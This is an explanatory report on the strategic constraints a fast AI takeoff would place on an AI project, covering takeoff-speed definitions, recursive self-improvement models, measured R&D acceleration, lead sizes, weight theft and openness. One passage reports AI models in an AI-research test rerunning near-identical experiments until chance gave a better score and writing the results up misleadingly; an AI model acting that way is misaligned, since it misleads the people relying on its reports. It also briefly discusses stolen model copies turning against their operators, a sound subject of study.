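# Strategic constraints on an AI project during a fast takeoff

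## What a fast takeoff is and why it constrains a project

A takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a fast takeoff, this takes days to months. The company or state programme building the system would then have to decide very quickly what to publish, whom to tell, how to guard its work and what to let the system do. The strategic constraints on an AI project are the limits that this speed puts on those choices.

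Researchers usually call the system at the start of a takeoff artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system at least as good as skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. They commonly call the system at the end superintelligence. A present-day AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, its weights, which a training process adjusts until the model does well at its tasks. Anyone who steals a copy of the weights and has enough computers can run the model without having to train it. Because developers train a model rather than write its behaviour line by line, they have only indirect influence over what it ends up pursuing. Alignment is the problem of making a model pursue what its developers intend, and keep doing so as it grows more capable.

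A project can put a model to work long before the public hears of it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. Such a system is past the experimental stage and doing real work. A fast takeoff would probably begin during internal deployment, because the work most likely to set it off is AI research.

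### How fast is fast

The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As summarized by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. In a slow takeoff, governments have time to negotiate treaties, train new experts and try one policy after another. In a moderate one, they can use existing institutions but cannot build new ones. In a fast one, almost everything depends on preparations people made beforehand.

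Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called a takeoff fast if it took days to months and slow if it took years to decades. This report uses their definition of fast takeoff, which includes some of what Bostrom would have called moderate.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) traces the argument for a fast takeoff to I. J. Good in the 1960s. If AI systems can do a large part of AI research, better systems produce still better ones, and years of progress might fit into months or weeks. In Bostrom's formulation, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the skilled effort that goes into improving it, divided by how strongly the system resists improvement. While people supply all the effort, that effort grows slowly. Once the system supplies much of it, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. If the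 system does all the work and the resistance is a constant k, then dI/dt = I/k, and intelligence I grows exponentially.

Bostrom also gave a more dramatic illustration, in which a system has doubled in capability every 18 months under constant human effort. From the moment the system supplies half of the effort itself, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and a thousandfold gain takes just under 18 months. Bostrom meant these numbers only as an illustration, and they depend on the large assumption that resistance keeps falling as capability rises. People have to measure how much AI actually speeds up AI research.

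In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed measuring the speed of takeoff by the growth of the world economy instead of by elapsed time. *Project Ideas* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, quotes his definition: a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even a slow takeoff would be fast by today's standards, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. Doubling in one year means growth about thirty times faster than today's. Unlike a measure of elapsed time, this test captures whether weaker AI systems will already have transformed the world by the time a very powerful one arrives.

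A takeoff can be fast by Bostrom's definition but slow by Christiano's. Suppose a system goes from human level to superintelligence in a week, but the time needed to build power stations and factories and get permits holds the economy back. World output then grows by a fifth each year for four years, enough to double it, and only later doubles within a single year.

A takeoff can also be fast by Christiano's definition and slow by Bostrom's. Suppose people produce a steady 100 units a year and AI output triples every year, from roughly 1.2 units to 3.7, 11, 33, 100 and 300. Total output is then 101, 104, 111, 133, 200 and 400. The last step is the first one-year doubling. Output nearly doubled over the four years before it, and a little growth in human output would complete that doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow by Christiano's definition. He works through this case in a reply to the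 post *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, from 0.125 units to 1.25, 12.5 and 125, total output is 100, 101, 112.5 and 225. The economy doubles in one year after hardly growing, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though AI output grew at a constant rate throughout. If the first human-level system had appeared twenty years earlier but been too expensive to be of much use, this same takeoff would count as slow by Bostrom's definition.

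In that reply Christiano also raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by his own test, from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with nearly all of it on cases close to the boundary. He still gave less than 10% to scenarios with a sudden leap. But a takeoff can be quick without one. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the work of the researcher Tom Davidson, describes early systems that speed up AI research a little and later ones that speed it up many times over, so the last stretch passes much faster than the first. The time available matters more to a project than national economic output, because its staff would face their hardest decisions before the output figures had moved.

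### A fast rise is not the same as a long lead

Bostrom also worried about who would be in charge afterwards. He defined a decisive strategic advantage as a superiority, in technology and otherwise, large enough for a single project or state to take complete control of the world. An actor could meet this definition but be too cautious or scrupulous to use its advantage.

That capabilities will rise fast and that one project will end up far ahead are separate claims, though people often conflate them. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that even a gradual takeoff might leave one project dominant, because a project that hoards its discoveries makes faster progress and so adds to its hoard faster than others add to theirs. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he withdrew a key step of this argument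 because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Speeding up the whole field can widen a project's lead in ideas, but it does not by itself lengthen the lead in time. If two identical cars accelerate up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other, the distance between them grows but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If most of the push comes from a wind that blows on both cars, as research that everyone can read helps every project, the gap in time shrinks.

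A lead that stays constant in time can still decide the outcome, because it becomes a much larger gap in capability as progress speeds up. In Bostrom's example, two projects are six months apart, and each needs a year to go from human level to superintelligence. The first nine months bring a project to the point where the system itself drives most of its further improvement, and the last three bring it to superintelligence. The leader finishes in month twelve, but the follower, which started in month six, reaches the nine-month point only in month fifteen. For those three months the leader has a superintelligence and the follower has nothing comparable. If the follower had stolen the leader's weights in month eleven, both would have improved quickly and neither would have been far ahead.

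Different constraints depend on different claims. A project would struggle to keep control of a rapidly improving system even if it had no rivals, but the case for hiding its research depends much more on having a lead worth protecting.

### Few people, little time

Societies normally spread decisions about a dangerous technology over years and across many institutions. Kwon and Casper point to pharmaceutical companies, which must submit trial protocols and results to the US drug regulator before and during testing, and to nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site. Courts, journalists, insurers and competitors respond later. A fast takeoff leaves most of these institutions no time to act. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says the world would have to handle its problems on a timescale far shorter than human institutions are built for, with no time for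 long deliberation or slow trial and error. Forethought's earlier *Project Ideas* gives a rough estimate that if technology advanced thirty times faster, a century's worth of progress would arrive in a few years. At that rate, a law that took two years to draft and pass would come into force after sixty years' worth of technological change.

Even when an AI system has begun to do most of a project's research, people still have to make the decisions, and only a few dozen or fewer might know enough about what is going on to make them. They would have to decide whether the latest test results are good enough to continue, whether to stop a training run, whom in government to call, and which colleagues may use the model. They would have only days to do this, probably while short of sleep and with a rival perhaps a few months behind.

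Internal deployment makes this group smaller still. Kwon and Casper describe in-house systems that run with fewer safeguards than the public versions, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request. These systems can also have permissions that no customer gets, such as changing experimental code or launching training runs. Companies already rely heavily on such systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI writes about 90% of the company's code. Systems that only staff use don't generate the user reports, outside research and press coverage that public products do, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls them the least transparent to the AI research community. The EU's AI Act and recent laws in California and New York partly cover internal use, but Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators still cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal systems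 exist or what they can do.

The strength of this argument depends on how long the takeoff lasts. If it takes several years, legislatures and outside experts regain much of their usual role. Even if it takes weeks, a project and its government can settle many questions in advance. Forethought argues that some measures, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them before the takeoff begins.

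### Yudkowsky's six requirements

So what would a project have to be like to cope? Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, gave an early systematic answer. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, wrote it in 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked what a good project would look like, and the text came out in 2022. It has six requirements:

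- Trustworthy command: the people with legal and practical control of the project, and of any AGI it runs, can be trusted with that control.
- Closure: the project is able to keep its research inside a trusted group, and does so by default.
- Operational security: spies and thieves cannot take the code, or enough information to recreate it within about a year.
- Commitment to the common good: leaders and staff are credibly committed to the welfare of people alive now and to a good long-term future.
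- Alignment mindset: someone with real technical authority can devise new and deep safety measures, and everyone expects alignment to be very hard and very dangerous.
- Resources: the project has the computing power, talent and unpublished insights for a lead of at least a year over less cautious rivals.

Yudkowsky graded each requirement in steps from "token" upwards. Token security means that random people are not allowed to wander through the building. Adequate security means that a major government could not quietly steal the work without an unusual effort. If a project that screens its staff thoroughly merges with one that does not, the merged project has unscreened people in the building, so its grade is not the average of the two.

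The details are contested, and some rest on premises that many researchers would not accept. Yudkowsky based his requirements for closure and security on the assumption that, for at least a year, the project will have an AGI that it cannot yet use safely but that anyone with the code could strip of its safeguards and run at full power. People who doubt that assumption will set different requirements. Alignment mindset is the hardest item for an outsider to check. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no clear instructions for acquiring it, and wrote that starting a sound project essentially meant trusting him or his colleague Nate Soares, with Christiano as a possible exception.

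Yudkowsky's list is mostly about the inside of one organisation, whereas *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) asks which considerations public policy should give extra weight if superintelligence is coming. Kokotajlo, who has since worked at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, co-wrote a roadmap called "AI 2040". As Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes it, the United States and China would adopt "tremendous transparency" about AI research to keep each other from racing, which is close to the opposite of closure.

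Closure is also easy to confuse with operational security and with capability secrecy, which is not on Yudkowsky's list. Closure means that the project's own people don't disclose its work in papers, talks, code releases, or conversations with colleagues who have no need to know. Operational security means preventing other people from stealing that work. Capability secrecy means hiding from outsiders what the best system can do, or that it exists at all. A company could announce that its new model designs better chips than any engineer, keep the training method to itself, and have the model's weights stolen in the same week. That company would have maintained closure but failed at operational security, and it would not have attempted capability secrecy.

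Capability secrecy can also arise without anyone choosing it, when a project uses its best system only in-house and doesn't announce it. The project could end that secrecy by showing a regulator its test results, without handing over the training method or the weights.

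## Speed and the size of the lead

How long a takeoff lasts depends mainly on how strongly AI systems help to produce better AI systems. People often call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement, but some use the term for any contribution AI makes to its own progress, and others only for AI that builds its successor without human help. In a July 2026 note, METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do, set the term aside and asked the narrower question of whether the feedback is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips (METR 2026).

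### How the loop works

The economist Charles Jones published the standard model of research-driven growth in 1995, with ordinary industries in mind. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let A be software efficiency. If developers find a method that trains an equally good model with half the computing power, A doubles. By one simple measure, the cost of matching a 2019 language model called GPT-2, A rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Let R be research input, which includes the work of human and AI researchers and the computing power they use for experiments. The growth rate of A is then

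g = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research input helps. If λ is 0.6, doubling R raises the growth rate by about 50%. It doesn't double it, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about a quarter. (Both values are only illustrations.)

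With a fixed research staff, R stays constant and growth slows as A rises. Economists see this pattern in industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has taken more and more researchers. But suppose AI does the research, on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets those chips do twice as much AI research work, so R grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives

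g = c · A^(λ−β)

If λ/β is greater than 1, each improvement raises the growth rate. If the ratio is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is less than 1, the growth rate falls over time.

With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, each doubling of A takes about 13% less time than the one before. If the first takes six months, the second takes 5.2 and the third 4.5, and the total stays under four years however many doublings there are. Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so a limit that the equation leaves out has to stop the process before then. If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

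The historical data don't settle whether λ/β is above or below 1 for AI research. If software efficiency and research input have both grown steadily, λ/β is the growth rate of the first divided by the growth rate of the second. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency has tripled each year, and that research staff and computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled, which puts the ratio at 1. Other estimates they list put software progress anywhere from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. With research input still tripling, these would give ratios from about 0.8 to 2.1.

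### Where the loop can break

The assumption that R grows in proportion to A is generous, because AI labour is only part of research input. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much research input rises when models improve. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. On their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If λ/β is 1, a 4.5-point gain has to double research input for the acceleration to sustain itself, or roughly 15% per point.

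Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and in the spring of 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Taken at face value, that is two doublings in 16 points, or about 9% per point. The loop was therefore not sustaining itself over this period, even on a productivity figure that Cunningham and colleagues think is too high. But 9% is an average, and they believe the effect per point has been rising.

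Computing power is the most discussed obstacle. AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips and time. The research group Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If a project suddenly gains ten thousand more AI researchers but no more chips, most of them may have to wait to run their experiments. An idea that can only be tested in a month-long training run will still take a month to test, however fast the researchers think.

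A lot depends on how far choosing experiments well can make up for running fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, but the two versions of their model gave different answers.

AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use half of the computing power, and AI cuts what one stage needs by a factor of a hundred but can't help with the other. The total computing power needed falls by just under half, and after that there is almost nothing left to gain from the first stage. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares today's AI agents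 to a robot that helps with the apple harvest but reaches only the low-hanging fruit.

The loop may speed up only in areas where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics. A project could then have a system that is far better than any human at improving algorithms but much weaker at judging a political situation or running a factory.

METR's note reviews these obstacles, does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and concludes that a long and rapid acceleration remains possible. Revenue from better models can also ease some of the obstacles by paying for more chips, but this takes longer than improving software because it requires building chips and data centres.

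### Measurements of the speed-up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt to measure the loop inside a leading company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

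Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

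METR's estimate that AI has sped up progress roughly 1.7-fold is higher than many people expected. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in the spring, reported an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that AI had made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive. Because progress also needs chips, Todd reckoned that this would speed up overall progress only about 1.2 times. If the same relation between productivity and progress holds at higher values, METR's estimate would require researchers to be about four times as productive. Anthropic's staff had reported that figure in the spring, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely. Either AI has become much more useful to researchers since then, or the relation is wrong, or the benchmark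 scores exaggerate how much faster real progress has become.

The companies' own figures are harder to interpret. Anthropic announced in September that its model Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. This is a share of the work and not a speed. If Claude did that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. (In practice Claude helps with much of the rest too.)

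OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. According to another OpenAI figure, cited in *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026), the number of workdays that AI agents put in per human researcher rose elevenfold in five months. This is much better evidence of how much OpenAI uses its agents than of how much it benefits from them.

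Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, though the company's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. On METR's *Notes* page, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold increase still implies a productivity gain of more than twofold.

Randomised trials don't depend on people judging their own speed correctly. METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. The trial compares two models on one task where success is easy to measure, so it doesn't show how much faster a whole laboratory works.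 But one would expect a gain of that size between two models if the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research were getting stronger.

Epoch AI tested whether AI can invent a new training method by itself (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of AI chip time, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training, and adjusting for that lowers the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

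Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both wrote up the results misleadingly. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training did better but still fell short of it, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty. The test covers a single invention, but it is good evidence that a takeoff with no people involved could not have begun with these models. It also suggests that people would be a bottleneck, since someone has to check results that the AI has inflated. However, an AI tool that makes human inventors much faster is enough to start the feedback loop, even if it can't invent anything by itself.

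Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration behind a doubled pace of AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. We can't tell from a single doubling whether it will compound, because a temporary spurt and the start of a self-sustaining acceleration would look the same in their first year. They would differ later, when the easy gains have run out and the growth rate either keeps rising or falls back.

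### What happens to a six-month lead

Suppose a rival is six months behind the leading project, and any project's research becomes five times faster once its AI passes a certain threshold. An "ordinary month" of progress is what a project achieved in a month before its AI passed the threshold.

The leader passes the threshold in month 0 and then makes five ordinary months of progress every calendar month. The rival passes it in month 6. By then the leader is 30 ordinary months ahead, up from six. After that both move at the same speed, so the gap stays at 30 ordinary months. The rival would need six calendar months to reach the leader's position, as it did at the start.

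If the leader pauses for three months at the threshold to do safety work, it resumes in month 3. It has then covered 15 ordinary months of progress when the rival arrives, half the lead it would have had without the pause. The final gap is the same whether the leader pauses just before the threshold, at it or some time after, because a three-month pause always shortens the lead by three calendar months. A six-month pause would eliminate the lead.

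If the rival steals the leader's weights in month 6, the lead falls to zero at once, provided the rival has enough chips to make full use of them. A theft at the start of the pause is worse, because the rival can continue at full speed while the leader does its safety work. When the leader resumes three months later, it is 15 ordinary months behind its less cautious rival.

| Speed-up after the threshold | Lead when the rival reaches the threshold | Lead with a three-month pause | Lead after theft in month 6 |
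|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 ordinary months | 3 | 0 |
| 2 times | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 times | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| 10 times | 60 | 30 | 0 |

The example exaggerates the leader's advantage in one respect. Real speed-ups arrive gradually, and a rival six months behind would already have some AI help. If the rival moves at twice the ordinary pace while the leader moves at five times that pace, the rival covers its remaining six months of ordinary progress in three months. The leader is then 15 months of ordinary progress ahead, rather than the 30 in the example.

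The calendar lead can also grow if the rival has too few chips to speed up as much. Suppose the rival passes the threshold in month 6 but only doubles its pace. By month 12, the leader has made 60 months of progress past the threshold, measured at the ordinary pace, and the rival has made 12. The rival would need two years to close that gap, so the leader could pause for a very long time without being overtaken. But to build that lead, the leader would have had to run a rapidly improving system at full speed for a year, when it would most have wanted to stop.

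### The leads that projects actually have

The example shows why a faster takeoff doesn't shorten the lead of one to two years that Yudkowsky says a project needs. A pause uses up calendar time, so a twelve-month pause requires a twelve-month lead whether research has sped up twofold or tenfold.

Published estimates of real gaps are much smaller. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated from benchmark scores that the best model with freely downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. The best American model of this kind, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A project with a three-month lead would lose all of it during the three-month pause in the example.

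These estimates don't quite measure what Yudkowsky had in mind. They compare models that the public can use, and a leading company may have a better one in-house. If it uses each new model internally for three months before release and its rivals release theirs at once, its true lead is three months longer than the published one. But the nearest rival of a company with a closed model may well be another such company, and the gap between those two can be smaller. Todd notes that Anthropic had been behind on the capabilities index before its Mythos model, so part of what looked like acceleration may have been catching up. The gap that matters most for takeoff is in the ability to do AI research, which neither estimate measures separately.

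A lead of a year or more is still possible, for instance if one project gets most of the world's chips or finds a method that others can't guess. But the publicly available figures give a project little reason to plan on one. With a lead of three to seven months, a project has time for a few short pauses, and it has to decide beforehand what to use them for.

### Does holding back make a later takeoff steeper?

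Some people argue that a project shouldn't hold back at all, even for safety. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that the safest combination was probably to reach AGI soon and then have a slow takeoff, partly because of unused computing power, often called compute overhang. If developers stop training larger models while factories keep making chips, they can use all the accumulated chips at once when training resumes, and capabilities jump instead of rising gradually. The argument also assumes that a month during takeoff is more valuable than a month before it. Its supporters say that researchers learn most about dangerous systems by studying similar ones, and that governments act when they can see the danger.

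The growth model gives a rough estimate of the effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Suppose all developers stop for a year just short of the threshold while chip production continues. They then have 3.3 times as much computing capacity for running AI researchers and experiments. With λ at 0.6, research goes about twice as fast as it would have without the pause, so a six-month takeoff shrinks to about three months. Developers could also train a much larger model straight away, which would make the first step more abrupt.

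The premise about a steeper takeoff is correct, at least if the chips do accumulate. But in this example, waiting gives the world twelve more months before the takeoff and three fewer during it. Going ahead at once is better only if a month of takeoff is worth more than four months of preparation. That could be true if safety researchers can learn almost nothing from present models. It is much less plausible if they already have more useful work than they can finish, or if governments need the year to pass a law.

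Chips also pile up only if somebody keeps paying for them. Companies buy them largely because they expect better models, and Cunningham and colleagues think that even minor obstacles to deployment would slow growth in revenue and computing power. There was little sign of idle chips in early 2026. Todd reports that the price of renting chips, which normally falls by about 30% a year, had risen by 30% in four months. A pause that also limited chip production would leave a much smaller stockpile.

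Limiting only the chips has a similar problem in reverse, because software could then get ahead of the hardware. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in large training runs. In an extreme version of their model, capability equals training computing power (T) multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithmic progress (A). Suppose both start at 1. If A rises to 10 during a freeze on T, capability stays at 1. If the freeze then ends and T also rises to 10, capability jumps to 100, whereas without the better algorithms it would have reached only 10. Researchers might not find such algorithms during a freeze, though, because they would have no large training runs to test them on and little reason to look.

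The argument is weakest when a single project is deciding whether to pause. Its rivals keep buying and using chips, so little unused computing power builds up worldwide. The project can also use its own chips for safety research or to serve customers, though it gives up part of its lead by pausing.

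## Closure and security against theft

Theft can wipe out a project's lead overnight, and publishing research can wear it away more slowly. Yudkowsky made closure and operational security two of his six requirements because he thought that more than the lead was at stake. If the system leaked at the wrong time, he expected someone to destroy the world with it. His argument has four premises:

1. For at least a year, the project has a powerful AGI that it can't yet safely use for the most urgent task, which is to stop anyone else from destroying the world.
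2. During that year, anyone who has the code can remove its safeguards and run it at full power, with catastrophic results.
3. A leak would put the code in the hands of several actors, such as intelligence agencies and commercial spies.
4. At least one of them would use it recklessly.

If all four are true, the project has to keep its results secret and prevent theft for the whole year. Yudkowsky asked for closure as well as security because he expected that anyone who learned the project's key ideas and hard-won lessons could build an AGI that nobody can align, with a tenth of the labour and in less time.

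### How well the premises hold up

The one-year figure comes from the scenario Yudkowsky thought most likely, and he gave no calculation for it, but some delay is plausible. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) gives the example of a control method that takes six months to design, install and test after the rest of the AI is working. Yudkowsky's premise also assumes that the project can spend a year holding back a system that could improve much faster.

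If the nearest rival is three to seven months behind, it will reach the same dangerous stage through its own work before a year-long delay ends. Even perfect secrecy would then prevent others from having such a system for only the first few months.

The claim that a thief could remove the safeguards has better support. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, puts the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). A thief would need to know the model's architecture as well as its weights, but the weights may reveal it. After a theft, the developer can no longer monitor or restrict the model's use.

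Running a stolen system at full power is harder than stealing it. A thief with ten thousand chips can run far fewer AI researchers than a project with a million, so the stolen copy would improve more slowly than the original. Yudkowsky wrote about stealing code, but today a thief who took the code without the weights would still have to do an expensive training run.

Whether a leak reaches several actors depends on how it happens. If somebody posts the weights online, anyone can get them, and RAND counts at least one case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. A spy agency has good reason to keep what it steals to itself, but several agencies may be trying. If ten agencies each have an independent 10% chance of success in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%, and the chance that two or more do is 26%. In practice the successes would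 probably cluster, because a weakness that lets one agency in would often let in others.

The last premise depends heavily on the number of thieves. If each holder of the system has an independent 20% chance of using it recklessly, the chance that at least one does so is 20% with one holder and 67% with five. Yudkowsky thought that the leaders of at least one state would fail to work through the alignment problem correctly for themselves, and that fear of one another would push all the states to hurry. Fear could make a normally careful government reckless once it learned that its enemies had the same system. However, spies who can copy the weights can probably also copy the project's internal warnings about the system. A government that reads and believes these warnings has as much reason to be careful as the project had.

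### What changes if progress is gradual

In a gradual takeoff, a project's best system is only somewhat better than the ones other people are running, so there is never a year when one set of weights could destroy the world and everybody else is defenceless. A thief who removes the safeguards gains a few months' advantage in capability, then faces companies, police forces and armies with systems of similar strength. The premise about the dangerous year therefore fails, as does the claim that running the stolen system at full power would be catastrophic. Leaks would still spread and some holders would still be reckless, but they could do less damage.

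Systems of similar strength may not keep the world safe if attack is much easier than defence. Bostrom's example is a microorganism that is cheap to engineer but prohibitively expensive to protect against. If AI makes such weapons possible, even a gradual takeoff leaves the world exposed to the most reckless actor who has the technology, and each additional holder adds to the risk.

Stolen copies also make poor defences against one another. Bostrom warns that AIs built from the same template may all have the same flaw in their controls. If five governments each relied on a copy of one stolen model for protection from the others, any situation that made one copy act against its operators could make all five do so.

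### Openness and the option of pausing

Bostrom's paper is mainly about whether AI developers should be open, by which he usually means publishing ideas and releasing code as promptly as possible. He thinks openness would speed up AI progress only modestly, and he worries more about its effect on the race between developers. When everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their chips and data, so more of them stay close to the front.

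A leader in such a race can't stop for six months to work on controls, or adopt safety measures that reduce performance, without losing its lead, possibly to someone less careful. If the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, a project with a large lead might still be able to use it for a while, but a project with three rivals just behind it could not. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards, and the harder it is for all of them to agree not to.

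A good argument for openness is that outsiders can help with safety. Developers can fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, because they get plenty of objective feedback on its abilities. Outside researchers may be less prone to groupthink, and they have less to gain from getting a product out quickly. Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will keep all the benefits of AI. If developers expect to share in those benefits even if they lose the race, they have less reason to rush.

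Bostrom concludes that the answer depends on what a project shares. He finds openness about safety techniques clearly good, as long as it doesn't give away much else, and he generally welcomes openness about a project's goals and how people govern it. He is much more doubtful about sharing science and source code late in the race. (He expects mixed effects from disclosing what a system can do.)

This division is sensible, but researchers can't always make it in practice. A method for keeping a model honest during training may also make the model more useful, and a paper that explains the method properly will have to describe the training.

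If the dangerous stage is still far off, anything a project publishes now will have spread by then anyway, so early openness does little harm. A project could therefore start open and close later. However, Bostrom points out that if everyone knows the project can close when it likes, its openness is no longer a credible promise to share the results.

Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, had already proposed such a plan to his colleagues in an email on 2 January 2016, weeks after the organisation began (UPI, 2024). He wrote that if takeoff is fast and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then releasing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous to build the unsafe one (Willison, 2024). He added that this person would need an "overwhelming amount of hardware", a condition that Yudkowsky's premises leave out.

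Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, because it helped with recruitment. Elon Musk, another founder, replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange after Musk sued the company.

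OpenAI was a non-profit with nothing to sell when the email was written, so the email is evidence, in this case, against some critics' suspicion that AI companies cite safety only to protect their profits. But a company can have both motives, and outsiders can't tell from its silence which one is stronger. The remark about recruitment also points to a practical difficulty with closing later, since people who joined because they wanted to publish may not agree to it. Yudkowsky calls closure adequate only when everyone on the project understands and agrees with it, and when information goes only to colleagues who need it.

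### An institute that stopped publishing

Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put closure into practice. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), director Nate Soares announced that the institute would keep most of its results internal unless it specifically decided to release them. In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Axios called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about publishing dangerous work.

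Soares worried that nobody can tell in advance whether an insight about alignment will also help people build more powerful AI. He thought it might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers. This makes results more trustworthy but doesn't make computers any faster, so publishing something like it would do no harm. But it might be more like probability theory, which can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning. In that case, publishing MIRI's work might bring forward the systems it was supposed to make safe.

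MIRI also adopted the policy so that its researchers could explore ideas before deciding whether to publish them. They had noticed themselves shying away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't thought through, and they said they could think more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would get out.

Soares expected substantial drawbacks. Hiring would be harder, donors would have less to judge the institute by, and outside scientists would give less useful feedback. On balance, he still expected research to go significantly faster.

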